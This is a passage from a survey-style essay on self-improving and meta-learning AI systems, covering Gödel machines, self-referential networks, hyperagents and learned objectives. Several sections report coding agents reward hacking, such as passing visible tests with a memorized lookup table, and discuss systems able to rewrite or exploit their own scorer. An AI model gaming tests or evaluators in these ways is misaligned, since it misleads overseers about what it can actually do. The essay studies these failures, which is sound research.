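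*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (2026) suggests that gains on a visible score often fail to carry over to hidden tasks. The experiments compared the two scores for three frontier models. In 73.8 percent of kernel optimizations, the visible score improved but the hidden one did not. The figure was 46.8 percent for ALE-Bench, a set of programming-contest problems. Longer searches raised the share of such cases from 26.4 percent after 10 steps to 57.8 percent after 100. The measure also counts noise and ordinary overfitting, so it doesn't show how often agents exploited faults in the scorer.

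### What the remedies leave fixed

Hidden tests can expose all of these problems except those they share with the visible tests. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 30 programming tasks with visible tests of single features and hidden tests that combined them. A database program might join tables correctly and group rows correctly, but fail on a request that requires both. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. One agent wrote a "compiler" that was a 2,900-line table of memorized test inputs. Additional search steps did not reliably close the gap between visible and hidden scores, since the agents were still optimizing for the visible tests.

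An outer loop can select on the hidden score instead. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system that rewrites a research agent's code. The agent sees only public scores while it works on a task, and the outer loop accepts a rewrite only if the average hidden score improves. In an eight-day run, the loop accepted seven of 99 proposals, and the average hidden score rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Selection on noise may explain part of this rise.

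Results from outside the loop are better evidence. On four other benchmarks, the final agent matched or beat one that engineers at Weco AI, the company behind both studies, had developed over two years. On kernel-writing tasks, which the search had not used, the rate of reward hacking fell from 55 to 32 percent. Selecting on hidden scores may have favored agents whose solutions hold up on new data, but 32 percent is still high. The tasks, the per-task spending limit and the rule of keeping the highest average stayed fixed during the run.

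Fresh tasks make it harder to adapt to a particular test, but they leave the generator fixed. In DiscoGen, people chose the fields, the programs, the datasets and the measures of performance. A field with m replaceable parts and d datasets has

(2ᵐ − 1) · (3ᵈ − 2ᵈ⁺¹ + 1)

combinations. The first factor counts the ways to choose at least one part for the agent to write. The second counts the ways to assign each dataset to meta-training, meta-test or neither, with at least one dataset in each of the first two groups. Two parts and four datasets already give 3 · 50 = 150 combinations, and variations such as the starting code and the measure of success multiply this to 900 tasks. DiscoGen's total is about 99 billion, but 98 percent of these tasks belong to a single field, multi-agent reinforcement learning, and reuse its 17 datasets. The total therefore says little about how varied the tasks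 are. Goldie and colleagues recommend choosing a field first and then a task within it.

Using several judges can reduce errors if they make different mistakes. Suppose three judges are each wrong in 20 percent of cases. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong in about 10 percent of cases, but if they always make the same errors, it is still wrong in 20 percent. Judge models with similar training data or instructions are likely to share some errors, and a search that selects on their combined verdict favors any candidate they all overrate. The judges' instructions and the rule for combining their votes remain fixed.

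Lange and colleagues used three language-model verifiers, one each for errors in compilation, memory access and numerical results. Their accuracies were 82, 80 and 73 percent respectively, but each figure comes from only 30 kernels and is quite uncertain. The verifiers chose which four of every eight proposed kernels to run on a graphics processor, and the hardware test still decided whether a kernel was correct. Adding the verifiers would therefore not have fixed any fault in that test.

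Human reviewers can change the evaluator. After the AI CUDA Engineer's errors were discovered, Lange and colleagues built a stricter benchmark that varies the inputs and starting values and measures running time in several ways, but they kept the goal of a fast and correct kernel. Reviewers could also decide that the goal is wrong, but only if they notice the problem, and Zhao and colleagues point out that coding agents on long tasks now produce more code than any developer can review. A person can plot a one-line loss such as DiscoPOP and see the dip where training might get stuck. For a long program, reviewers have to rely mostly on automated tests, and they may miss the same cases in writing the tests as in reading the code.

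## Self-referential learning without separate meta-levels

People also have to write the outer loop. DiscoRL's developers chose how to calculate the meta-gradient, and the DiscoPOP team wrote the prompt that asked GPT-4 for new losses. A further loop can improve such choices, as when Goldie and colleagues had Claude revise the instructions of an algorithm-discovery agent, but then people have to design that loop. The top level always stays as people wrote it. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes this as an infinite regress, because each new level only moves the limitation upward.

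A fast weight programmer is a neural network that keeps rewriting the weights of a second network while it runs. Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself* that researchers can add a third network to program the first, but the top network's weights stay fixed after training.

Self-referential learning is proposed as a way to end the regress of meta-levels by using a single system that can change its own learning procedure. The changed procedure then makes the next change, so the system doesn't need a separate procedure above it. Something still has to determine which changes last, and the main designs differ mostly in how they do this.

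### From the 1987 thesis to self-modifying weights

Jürgen Schmidhuber made the first proposals in his 1987 diploma thesis. One of them used genetic programming, an evolutionary search over programs, to find better methods of genetic programming. In *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987*, Schmidhuber (2026) recalls that it had a meta level, a meta-meta level and so on, so it was still a stack of levels. The thesis also described self-referential learning mechanisms for maximizing a payoff.

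In 1993, he proposed a self-referential weight matrix, a neural network that can change all its own weights. Every weight had a numbered address, and the network had special inputs and outputs for reading and changing the weight at any address. Irie and colleagues replaced this one-at-a-time access with an update that changes many weights at once. At each step, the matrix W takes an input x and produces four things:

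y, k, q, β = W · φ(x)

Here y is the ordinary output, and the other three control the self-change. The function φ turns a list of numbers into positive numbers that sum to 1. The matrix then changes by

W ← W + σ(β) · [W · φ(q) − W · φ(k)] ⊗ φ(k)

The key k selects the part of the matrix to change, and the query q selects the part that supplies the new values. The sigmoid σ turns β into a learning rate between 0 and 1, and the outer product ⊗ spreads the change over the columns that the key selects.

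Suppose W has two columns, and an input x makes φ(x) very close to (1, 0), so that the outputs come from the first column. Suppose the key selects the first column and the query the second. If the entry that produces β is 0 in the first column and 2 in the second, the learning rate is σ(0) = 0.5, and the whole first column moves halfway toward the second. Its β entry rises from 0 to 1, and the entries that produce the key and the query move too. When the same input returns, the learning rate will be σ(1) = 0.73, so the first update has raised the learning rate for the next one.

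Gradient descent trains only the initial values of W, using an ordinary loss or reward chosen by people. *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* (2023), which applies the same design to learning a series of tasks, describes these initial values as encoding a "seed self-modification algorithm". The network can't change the training objective, the form of the two equations or the function φ. In the game experiments of Irie and colleagues, W returned to its initial values after every episode, so the network's changes to W did not accumulate across episodes.

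Irie and colleagues trained one self-referential network to play six ProcGen games and tested it on unseen levels. It scored 20.0 on a normalized scale, compared with 15.3 for the same network without self-modification. A fast weight programmer with a fixed top level scored 18.6, and this is behind the self-referential network by less than the variation between runs. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from changing weights during play, which doesn't require self-reference. A test in which the images suddenly switched from handwritten characters to photographs provides somewhat better evidence for self-reference. The self-referential network classified 53.3 percent of the photographs correctly, compared with 50.4 percent for the fast weight programmer.

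After training, nothing checks the network's changes to itself against the original objective. Irie and colleagues acknowledge that, in the long run, these changes may not preserve that objective.

### The success-story algorithm

A system that changes itself throughout its life needs a way to undo bad changes. In 1994, Schmidhuber proposed agents that live a single life with no resets or repeated trials. The agent's policy assigns probabilities to instructions in a general programming language, and some of these instructions change those probabilities. *Reinforcement learning with self-modifying policies* defines such a policy as one that contains the modifiable parts of its own learning algorithm.

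*Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering, 1997) describes an algorithm that undoes a policy's changes to itself when they are not followed by faster reward. The algorithm stores the information needed to reverse each change. From time to time, it calculates the average reward per step since each surviving change. Each of these averages must be higher than the average since the previous surviving change, and the average since the earliest one must be higher than the average over the agent's whole life. If either condition fails, the algorithm undoes the most recent change and checks again.

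For example, suppose an agent has earned 100 points in 1,000 steps, or 0.10 per step. It made change A at step 400 and has earned 72 points since, or 0.12 per step. It made change B at step 800 and has earned 20 points since, or 0.10 per step. The rate since B is lower than the rate since A, so the algorithm undoes B and keeps A. If the agent then earns only 30 points in the next 1,000 steps, its rate since A will be 0.064, just below its lifetime average of 0.065, and the algorithm will undo A as well.

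Each check counts all the reward since a change, so an early change gets credit for helping later ones succeed. This matters for a system that learns how to learn, because a better way of making changes may bring no reward until it has produced a good change. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) reports that agents of this kind solved a complex task in a partially observable environment using only self-modification.

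The agent can't alter the reward or the test for undoing changes, but its policy can influence when the test takes place, and the timing can affect which changes survive. The test also relies on correlation. If the environment happens to give more reward after a useless change, the change will survive, and if it happens to give less after a useful one, the algorithm may undo it. Because the agent has only one life, it can't repeat the same period without the change.

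### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber's next design replaced this test with mathematical proof. A Gödel machine starts with an ordinary program for acting in its environment and a second program that searches for proofs. The machine also stores axioms that describe its hardware, its own initial code, what is known about the environment, and a utility function u. A typical choice for u is the expected sum of future rewards over the rest of the machine's life:

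u = E[r(now) + … + r(T)]

The proof searcher looks for a new program together with a proof that

u(switch to the new program now) > u(keep the current program)

When it finds such a pair, the machine runs the new program, which may rewrite any of the software, including the proof searcher.

Keeping the current program also means continuing to search, so the proof must account for any better rewrite the searcher would find later. Suppose a machine earns 1 point per step and has 1,000 steps left. One rewrite takes 10 steps, doubles its earnings and deletes the proof searcher, for a total of 990 · 2 = 1,980 points. If the machine waits, after 100 steps it will find another rewrite that also takes 10 steps but triples its earnings, for a total of 100 + 890 · 3 = 2,770. The inequality is false for the first rewrite, so no sound proof of it can exist. Schmidhuber concludes that every rewrite the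 machine carries out is globally optimal, given its utility function and axioms. He also concludes that all the meta-levels are "collapsed into one", because a proof that a rewrite is useful already covers its effects on all later rewrites.

The machine may even replace its utility function, but only after proving that the replacement is better according to the old one. It can't rewrite parts of memory that the hardware reserves, such as the clock. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, two bits of memory can be changed only by inputs from outside, and the machine earns 3 points whenever both are 1. The machine can rewrite its software to bring about more inputs that set both bits to 1, but it can't set them itself.

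Proof is a demanding standard. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine has to ignore some improvements that would help. With limited time and memory, it also has to ignore those whose proofs it can't find soon enough. Schmidhuber replies that without a proof of a rewrite's usefulness, "humans cannot do much either". This is unpersuasive because engineers regularly adopt improvements they have tested but can't prove. He also notes that the machine only has to prove which option is better, without calculating either utility. For instance, it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth the short time needed to rewrite it.

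The guarantee also depends on the axioms, because if they describe the environment wrongly, a rewrite can be harmful even when its proof is valid. A rewrite that is optimal for u also need not make the machine more capable. In Schmidhuber's example, the environment rewards repeating one simple action forever, so the machine might delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. More than twenty years later, Zhang and colleagues still describe proof-based self-improvement as impractical in real-world settings.

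### Giving more compute to better performers

Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2022), in *Eliminating Meta Optimization Through Self-Referential Meta Learning*, returned to self-modifying neural networks and tried to do without the gradient descent that sets their initial weights. They first asked what self-reference adds. A network with fixed weights and enough memory can store a copy of a self-referential network and carry out its self-modifications there, so both kinds of network can represent the same learning procedures. If an ordinary optimizer trains the initial weights, self-reference doesn't extend what a system can learn to do, though it may make training easier or harder.

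The difference matters when there is no such optimizer. A network with memory would be left with arbitrary fixed weights, while a self-referential network can change all its weights itself. Kirsch and Schmidhuber call their method fitness monotonic execution:

1. Start with a randomly initialized self-referential network in a pool.
2. Pick a network from the pool, choosing those with a higher average reward more often.
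3. Run it for 1,000 steps, during which it acts and changes its own weights.
4. Put the changed network into the pool and go back to step 2.

The networks used nearly the same update as the modern self-referential weight matrix. The only outside influence on their weights was the choice of which networks to run. Copies differed because of randomness in the environment and in how the networks chose actions.

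In the first experiment, a network had to choose between two options, one of which always gave a reward of 1 and the other 0. After about 40 rounds of self-modification and selection, the method found a network that always chose the better option. Hill climbing, which adds random noise to the weights and keeps the best result, did equally well. On Cartpole, where an agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the self-modifying networks improved faster than hill climbing, even though Kirsch and Schmidhuber had tuned the amount of noise hill climbing used. The best policy balanced the pole for about 100 steps.

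In a third experiment, the two options swapped payoffs at random times. Only networks that received the last reward as an input learned to switch. The selected networks therefore contained a simple learning procedure that responded to reward, although nobody had written it or trained it with gradients.

Kirsch and Schmidhuber take the Cartpole result to suggest that selection favored networks with better ways of changing themselves. That may be right, but the self-referential update could also have produced more useful variation than random noise from the start. Comparing the self-changes of early and late networks on the same starting policy would help distinguish these explanations. The tasks were also very small, and they call the evaluation minimalistic.

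The networks could not change their own architecture, the reward, or the rule that gives more computing time to better performers. Selection by reward resembles an evolutionary outer loop in which the candidates generate their own mutations. Kirsch and Schmidhuber leave open whether their method is still a minimal meta-optimizer.

### Hyperagents

Hyperagents apply self-reference to programs built around a language model. Zhang and colleagues, from Meta and several universities, started from the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), a 2025 system in which a coding agent rewrites its own code. The DGM tests each new version on programming tasks instead of proving that it is better. But a fixed procedure, written by people, analyzes the agent's failures and generates instructions for improving it. This design works for programming because an agent that gets better at programming can also get better at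 editing itself, whereas getting better at a task like judging scientific papers doesn't bring that benefit.

A hyperagent combines a task agent, which solves the problem, and a meta agent, which edits code. Both belong to the same program, so the meta agent can edit itself. At first, the task agent makes a single call to the language model, and the meta agent's instruction is to modify any part of the code. The meta agent also has access to earlier versions and their scores.

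The system keeps every version that runs in an archive and chooses which ones to develop further. The weight of each version in this random choice is

1/(1 + e^(−10(s − m))) · 1/(1 + n)

where s is its score, m is the average of the three best scores and n is the number of working versions already made from it. If m is 0.6, a version that scores 0.6 and has no descendants has a weight of 0.5. After four descendants its weight is 0.1, slightly less than the 0.12 of an untried version that scores only 0.4. Weaker versions therefore get a chance to lead to something better.

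### Test scores and ablations

In programming, hyperagents improved from 0.084 to 0.267 on the full Polyglot benchmark. The DGM had gone from 0.142 to 0.307, so making the meta agent editable brought no clear advantage there. Two other areas gave a better test of the idea. In paper review, the agent had to predict whether a conference had accepted a paper. In robotics, it had to write a reward function for training a simulated four-legged robot. It practiced on rewards for walking forward and was tested on rewards for raising the robot's body as high as possible. The scores are medians of five runs on held-out tasks:

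| System | Paper review | Robot reward |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents, fixed meta agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents, no archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Original DGM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DGM, adapted by hand to each area | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hand-designed solution | 0.630 | 0.348 |

Removing either the editable meta agent or the archive made the results much worse. But the zeros in paper review make the difference look larger than it is. The initial agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, so its score doesn't measure how well it judged papers. At one point during a run, a hyperagent accepted 99 percent of papers and was right 49 percent of the time. An agent could therefore get most of the way from 0 to 0.710 by fixing the format and accepting nearly everything.

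Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference between hyperagents and the hand-adapted DGM in either area. They report that hyperagents differed from the other versions at the 5 percent significance level on a Wilcoxon signed-rank test. With five pairs of runs, this test can give a p-value below 5 percent only if it is one-sided. They compared systems after equal numbers of iterations, although evolved agents may make more calls to the language model per iteration.

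### Whether improvement skills transferred

The fourth area, grading solutions to mathematical Olympiad problems, tested whether hyperagents had learned something general about improving agents. Zhang and colleagues took hyperagents that had evolved on paper review and robotics, froze their meta agents and let them develop graders for 50 iterations. The best graders reached a median accuracy of 0.630, starting from zero. Experiments with only one part transferred showed where the gain came from:

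| Transferred from earlier runs | Gain in grading accuracy |
|---|---|
| Neither part | 0.0 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 |
| Both | 0.630 |

The meta agent was clearly responsible for the gain. In earlier runs, hyperagents had written tools for recording scores across versions and a memory for storing conclusions, such as which version was too harsh on papers and which was better balanced. Nobody had asked for these tools, which are useful in any area. However, the initial grader also failed because of its output format, so part of the gain may come from a meta agent that had learned to fix this particular problem.

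Earlier experience mainly helped hyperagents improve faster. When Zhang and colleagues let the meta agents keep changing for 200 iterations, hyperagents with earlier experience reached 0.640 and those without it reached 0.610, which is not a significant difference. Starting from an existing hand-designed grader, a hyperagent raised accuracy on the full benchmark from 0.561 to 0.601.

Hyperagents can't change the language model, the tasks, the evaluator, the number of iterations or, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing which versions to develop. Zhang and colleagues made this last rule editable in a separate experiment. The system began by choosing versions at random and soon wrote rules that balanced choosing high-scoring versions against choosing untried ones. Its average test score over paper review and robotics was 0.491, compared with 0.428 for random choice throughout and 0.532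 for the hand-written rule. None of these differences was significant.

### The claim of unlimited self-improvement

Schmidhuber has aimed since 1987 to build AI systems that can keep improving themselves, with no limits except "the limits of computability and physics". In *On Learning How to Learn Learning Strategies* (1994), he claimed that his agents could improve how they learn, and how they improve their learning, "without significant theoretical limitations". He argued that a general programming language can express any learning algorithm that a computer can run. If a system's learning algorithm is written in such a language and can rewrite itself, no learning algorithm is ruled out in advance.

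This claim is about which algorithms the system could reach, not whether it will find them. Hyperagents can write any program in Python, yet their progress leveled off within a few hundred iterations. Zhang and colleagues suggest the fixed tasks and scores may be the reason. They regard unbounded or accelerating improvement as a long-term aim, not something their results demonstrate. Schmidhuber thinks full self-improvement will require machines that improve their own hardware.

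The claim is also more about how a system learns than about what it learns to achieve. Schmidhuber places the self-modifying code inside a framework that keeps only "useful" changes, and judging usefulness requires a standard, such as reward per step or a utility function. Whether that standard must always stay fixed is a separate question, but Zhang and colleagues had a practical reason not to let hyperagents edit their evaluator, because a hyperagent that could do so could raise its score without getting better at anything.

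## Whether a learned objective can leave its designers' target behind

A learning system can leave its designers' target behind in three senses. It can train on a different loss from the one they would have written, it can reach results or concepts they did not foresee, or versions of it can come to be selected by a standard they did not set. Any of these can happen without the others, so each needs its own test.

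Many systems have dropped the hand-written loss. Baikal pushes networks away from the near-certainty that cross-entropy rewards, and Learned Policy Gradient (LPG) trains agents without a hand-written value function. But designers usually drop a loss to do better on another score they also chose.

There are also clear cases of unforeseen results. Nobody programmed Disco103 to cope with different reward sizes, yet its memory helps it do so. Other discoveries turned out to be familiar, such as LPG's predictions, which came close to an ordinary value function. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, propose a way to make surprise measurable. An observer watches a system produce a series of things, such as designs or policies, and tries to predict later ones from earlier ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's expected error in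 predicting item T after seeing the first t items. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

- Novelty: for any t and any later T, there is a still later T′ with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T).
- Learnability: seeing more items before T always lowers the error in predicting T.

A television showing random noise fails the novelty condition once the observer has learned the distribution of the noise. If someone keeps switching to unrelated channels, the television stays novel, but the earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

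Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, as open-ended for human observers because it kept finding strategies that surprised experts and that they could learn from. Its goal was always to win at Go, so surprising results don't require a new target. Their definition of open-endedness also requires the observer to choose a fixed measure of error without knowing the system. Otherwise, an observer could ignore what the system produces and call any system open-ended.

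### The argument that the target only moves up

The remaining sense, selection by a standard the designers did not set, faces a general objection. Let A(η, D, s) be the model that inner training produces from meta-parameters η, tasks D and a random seed s. The outer loop then scores η by

F(η) = M(A(η, D, s))

Once people have specified the tasks, the seed and the rest of the training program, F gives exactly one number for each η. If the tasks and seeds vary at random, F is an average over them and is still fixed. However strange the learned loss is, the outer loop keeps it only because of its score on M.

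Adding a level doesn't change this, because any finite stack of levels has a score at the top that nothing below it changes. The levels also don't have to be separate. Lu, Towers and Foerster (2023), in *Arbitrary Order Meta-Learning with Simple Population-Based Evolution*, proved for a simple setting that ordinary evolution implicitly optimizes meta-parameters of every order. Variants whose descendants improve faster tend to leave more descendants, so a single fitness score can favor learning, learning to learn and so on.

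Some definitions of self-improvement assume a fixed score. In *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025), a utility function rates an agent on each task, and the designer looks for the strategy that maximizes total utility. *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (2026) includes systems that revise how they evaluate their own changes, but notes that the controller making these revisions may stay fixed.

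The argument needs a correction for warm starts, in which researchers continue inner training from its current weights after each outer update instead of beginning again. They often do this to save compute. The score of η then also depends on earlier values of η. In the one-parameter example, φ = 6 gives a perfect score of 0 if θ starts at 0. If θ has already reached 3, the same φ moves it to 4.5, and M is 1.125. F is therefore no longer a fixed function of φ alone, although M still contains the designers' target of 3. Vicol, Lorraine and colleagues (2022), in *On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization*, found that the outcome depends heavily on whether training starts warm or cold, and on how the outer loop approximates its gradient.

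With that correction, the argument is hard to dispute, but mainly because it rests on so few assumptions that it would apply to almost any program with a score. It identifies what the outer loop selects for, but not what the selected system will be like.

### An objective that changes during an agent's life

*Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning with an Objective Discovered Online* (Xu, van Hasselt and colleagues, 2020) is a good test case because its agents' objective keeps changing throughout training. Its algorithm, FRODO, discovers an objective for one agent on one task while that agent learns, whereas most outer loops train many agents and then freeze the discovered rule.

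In an ordinary actor-critic algorithm, the return G appears twice. The value estimate V moves toward G, and the policy changes in the direction

(G − V) · ∇log π(a|s)

FRODO replaces G in both places with the output of a neural network that takes a stretch of the agent's experience as input. After updating the agent five times with this learned target, the algorithm tests it on new experience using a conventional outer loss with a hand-designed G. It then adjusts the network using the meta-gradient of that loss and repeats the cycle.

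Xu and colleagues first tested FRODO on Catch, where rewards come only when the ball lands. Each inner update used only three steps, which is too short a lookahead for perfect play, while the outer loss used the full return. The agents still learned to play perfectly, so the network must have discovered a form of bootstrapping. Its inputs helped, because they included the agent's value estimate for the next state, which is the main ingredient of bootstrapping.

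The second test was a random walk along five positions. Leaving on the right always earned a reward of 1, while the reward for leaving on the left switched between 0 and −1 every 960 steps. Without discounting, the correct value of the middle position alternated between 0.5 and 0. FRODO's predictions were more accurate on average than those of TD(λ), a standard method, at any tested setting of TD(λ), and they recovered better after each switch.

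In tests on 57 Atari games, FRODO took its outer loss from IMPALA, a hand-designed actor-critic algorithm that was also the baseline. IMPALA's return, V-trace, corrects for experience generated by a slightly older policy. FRODO learned more slowly than IMPALA at first but had a higher median score by the end of training, after 16 billion frames per game. In eight games examined more closely, the gap between the learned target and V-trace varied over time and between games, and it stayed small throughout only in *Pong*.

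So FRODO drops the designers' loss for its inner updates, and what replaces it is not a copy of the outer loss. The outer loss still decides which targets survive. Xu and colleagues also had to add a second hand-written requirement to it, that each target should roughly equal the next reward plus the discounted next target:

Gₜ ≈ rₜ₊₁ + γGₜ₊₁

Performance on the eight games dropped significantly without this term, and it also suffered when the term had too much weight. Agents did poorly when the network produced a whole loss instead of a target. Xu and colleagues suspect that a bad loss can make a single agent's training diverge, with no later lifetime in which to correct it.

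The outer loss partly depends on the learned target it is used to evaluate. On Atari, the V-trace formula is fixed, but it bootstraps from the agent's own value estimates, which the learned target trains. The game's rewards tie the process to something outside the agent.

### How much a fixed score determines

A fixed score may constrain the result of a search very little. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) distinguishes the ideal objective, which is what the designers want, from the explicit incentives that drive the search and from the agent incentives that the resulting agents act on. The paper uses biological evolution as an example. Evolution's explicit incentive is to survive and reproduce. That incentive includes nothing about intelligence, yet evolution produced human beings, who use birth control and pursue art and justice.

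*Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) goes further and claims that open-ended systems have no fixed, explicit objective at all. This is true if an objective has to describe the outcome people want, but not if a rule for deciding what to keep also counts, because the program must contain such a rule. The disagreement is partly about words, but in practice, when the rule is broad, designers can't predict much about the outcome from the score, and guidance that works early in the search may stop working later.

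The evolutionary example also mixes two senses of leaving a target behind: agents can come to want something else, or the standard that selects them can change. A person who decides not to have children acts on desires that differ from reproductive success, but natural selection still works on the population by the same standard as before. The same distinction applies to trained agents.

A search may also fail to find the candidate that scores best. For example, the truncated meta-gradients that Jackson and colleagues tried missed a kind of learning rule that evolutionary search found. The result depends on step sizes, starting points and chance as well as the top-level score. These influences can make a search miss the designers' target, but they don't replace that target, because none of them ranks candidates by a new standard.

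### When the evaluator changes too

The formula for F also assumes that the tasks and the evaluator are fixed in advance. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) let the evaluator improve along with the agents. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) groups their system with Escher-Loop, in which agents refine themselves against a changing benchmark.

The Red Queen Gödel Machine evolves programs that contain both task agents, such as a paper writer, and evaluators, such as a paper reviewer. In each epoch of the search, one frozen reviewer grades all the writers while the system tests rival reviewers on papers with known human decisions. At the end of the epoch, the best rival replaces the current reviewer if it scores higher, and the system deletes all the results that depended on the old reviewer.

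To avoid promoting a lucky reviewer, the system compares cautious estimates of accuracy. It uses a low percentile of the values that remain plausible given the test results. At the 5th percentile, a reviewer that is right on 75 of 100 papers gets about 0.67, and one that is right on 8 of 10 gets only 0.53. If every estimate is within δ of the true accuracy Q, then

Q(new reviewer) ≥ Q(old reviewer) − 2δ

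With δ = 0.03, for example, a reviewer with a true accuracy of 0.80 can't give way to one below 0.74.

The writers in this system are judged by a standard that nobody wrote. Four automated reviewers accepted 38.8 percent of papers from a co-evolved writer, compared with 21.8 percent from a writer found with a fixed reviewer at similar cost. One of the four reviewers came from the co-evolution itself, but the co-evolved writer still leads when that reviewer is excluded, at 42 percent compared with 25.7 percent. However, the reviewers disagreed widely, accepting between 2 and 81 percent of the co-evolved writer's papers, and no person reviewed any of those papers.

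The reviewers have to match human decisions, so people's judgement still controls the search indirectly. Iacob and colleagues loosened this control in one respect. Reviewers from the fixed-evaluator search had accepted AI-written papers 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human-written ones, so the new system also rewarded reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that their predecessor had accepted. The resulting reviewer treated the two kinds of paper about equally and agreed with 80 percent of the human decisions, less than the more lenient reviewer. This may correct a bias, but the people who wrote the rule assumed that the previously accepted papers deserved rejection.

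### A scorer that the system can rewrite

The simple form of the argument fails if the system can change M itself. Suppose a program stores the designers' target of 3 in a file, and the model it trains can write to that file. A model with θ = 100 can then get a perfect score by changing the 3 to 100. The score no longer measures distance from what the designers wanted, and the outer loop will select models that make such changes.

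A defender of the argument could count the file and the rules for editing it as part of the system. Those rules are fixed, so the top level is still fixed. This saves the argument but removes most of its content, because the fixed part is now only a description of how the program runs, and nobody chose it as a target.

A system's ability to rewrite its own objective can be limited. A Gödel machine, for example, may replace its utility function only if it proves that the change is better according to the old one. Exploiting a faulty evaluator is different, because a program can get a false score without changing the evaluator that people wrote.

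### AI-generating algorithms

In *AI-GAs*, Clune (2019) makes the most ambitious case for abandoning a specific target. He argues that most researchers look for the building blocks of intelligence one at a time and assume that somebody will eventually combine them. An AI-generating algorithm would instead learn as much as possible automatically. Its three pillars are learning the architecture, learning the learning algorithm, and generating the environments in which agents learn.

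Clune gives two main reasons. Learned systems have repeatedly overtaken hand-designed ones in computer vision and other fields. And Darwinian evolution, a simple algorithm, has produced general intelligence once, although it needed an enormous amount of computation. He thought this path was more likely than the manual one to reach general AI first, but he was highly uncertain.

Environments can be generated with or without a specific goal. Generative Teaching Networks, which Clune helped develop, generate artificial images to train a student network to recognize real handwritten digits. They resemble dataset distillation, except that a network generates the images. Students learned the task four times faster from the artificial images than from real ones.

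Clune expects that optimizing for a specific goal will fail to produce general AI. Selecting bacteria by their IQ test results would be useless, because every bacterium would score zero. A score can also lead the search to a dead end. In some problems where this happens, an algorithm that ignored the reward and looked only for new behavior found solutions that reward-driven search missed, so setting a target aside during the search can help reach it.

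His alternative is open-ended. POET, an early example, evolves obstacle courses together with simulated robots that cross them. It copies and alters existing courses, rejects any that are too hard for every robot or too easy for any of them, and moves robots between courses when they do better elsewhere. A robot that learned on one course can therefore replace a robot stuck with a poor way of moving on another. But POET's courses vary only in features such as hills, gaps and tree trunks, so it can't invent other kinds of challenges, such as a door or a chess game.

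This approach needs no definition of intelligence, since Clune expects people to recognize general AI when they see it. It still needs a reward for the program that generates environments, and he says he doesn't know what that reward should be. His most promising idea is to reward environments that agents from earlier environments learn faster than new agents would, provided there is still something to learn. Researchers would still have written this standard, even though it doesn't mention any particular skill.

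Later papers took up questions Clune had left open. *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration* (2022) objects that such a system might produce a large population of specialists, and proposes aiming for a single generalist instead. *OMNI* (2023) chooses tasks using a model of what people find interesting, and suggests that feedback from people or from AI could update that model. If the feedback came from AI, another model's judgement would guide the search instead of people's.

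Clune himself warns that people would have less control over the values of an AI produced this way, and that a harshly competitive environment could favor deception or violence. In the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah agreed that the research program was natural to pursue but pointed out that it closely resembles a known safety problem, in which training produces a model that itself optimizes for something, except that here researchers would be producing such a model on purpose. He also doubted that simulated environments could easily become complex enough. Hughes and colleagues cite AdA as an example of that limit. The agent trained on a space of 25 billion task variants but stopped showing new abilities after about a month, partly because the tasks were not rich enough.

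### Who controls the scorer

The table compares the main systems by what they learn and by who can change the score that selects it.

| System | What is learned | What scores it | Who can change the scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeLO | Optimizer | Final training loss | Developers |
| LPG | Update rule and the meaning of predictions | Agents' return, plus four regularization terms | Developers |
| DiscoRL | Targets for the policy and predictions | Estimated performance of many agents | Developers |
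| DiscoPOP | Preference loss | MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as judge | Developers |
| FRODO | Update target during one agent's life | Actor-critic loss and consistency term | Developers, though learning alters the value estimates in the loss |
| POET | Robot controllers and obstacle courses | Performance on each course, and limits on difficulty | Developers |
| Hyperagents | Task agent and meta agent | Results on fixed tasks | Developers |
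| Red Queen Gödel Machine | Task agents and evaluators | Tests or the current evaluator for agents, mainly human labels for evaluators | The search replaces evaluators, under rules that developers set |
| Gödel machine (theoretical) | Any of its software | Proof of higher utility | The machine, if its current utility function favors the change |

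## Learned losses as means or as new goals

The scorer determines which learned objectives survive, but an agent trained on one of them may pursue something else. Take a delivery robot whose reward comes from an outer loop. The word "objective" could then refer to four things:

- The meta-objective could be the number of parcels the robot delivers over its lifetime.
- The reward might include points for a full battery, because a robot with an empty one delivers nothing.
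- The loss that changes the robot's weights can be learned too, or it can be a standard formula applied to the reward.
- The pursued goal is whatever the trained robot steers toward when its circumstances change. This could be delivering parcels, keeping the battery full, or neither.

The points for a full battery are a surrogate. They exist only because charging tends to increase deliveries. If the robot kept charging while parcels went undelivered, a full battery might have become a terminal goal, one the robot pursues for its own sake.

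Training a system with a loss does not by itself make reducing that loss the system's goal, because many internal procedures can produce a low loss on the training data. A network that classifies images with low cross-entropy need not represent cross-entropy internally, let alone search for ways to reduce it.

### The optimal reward problem

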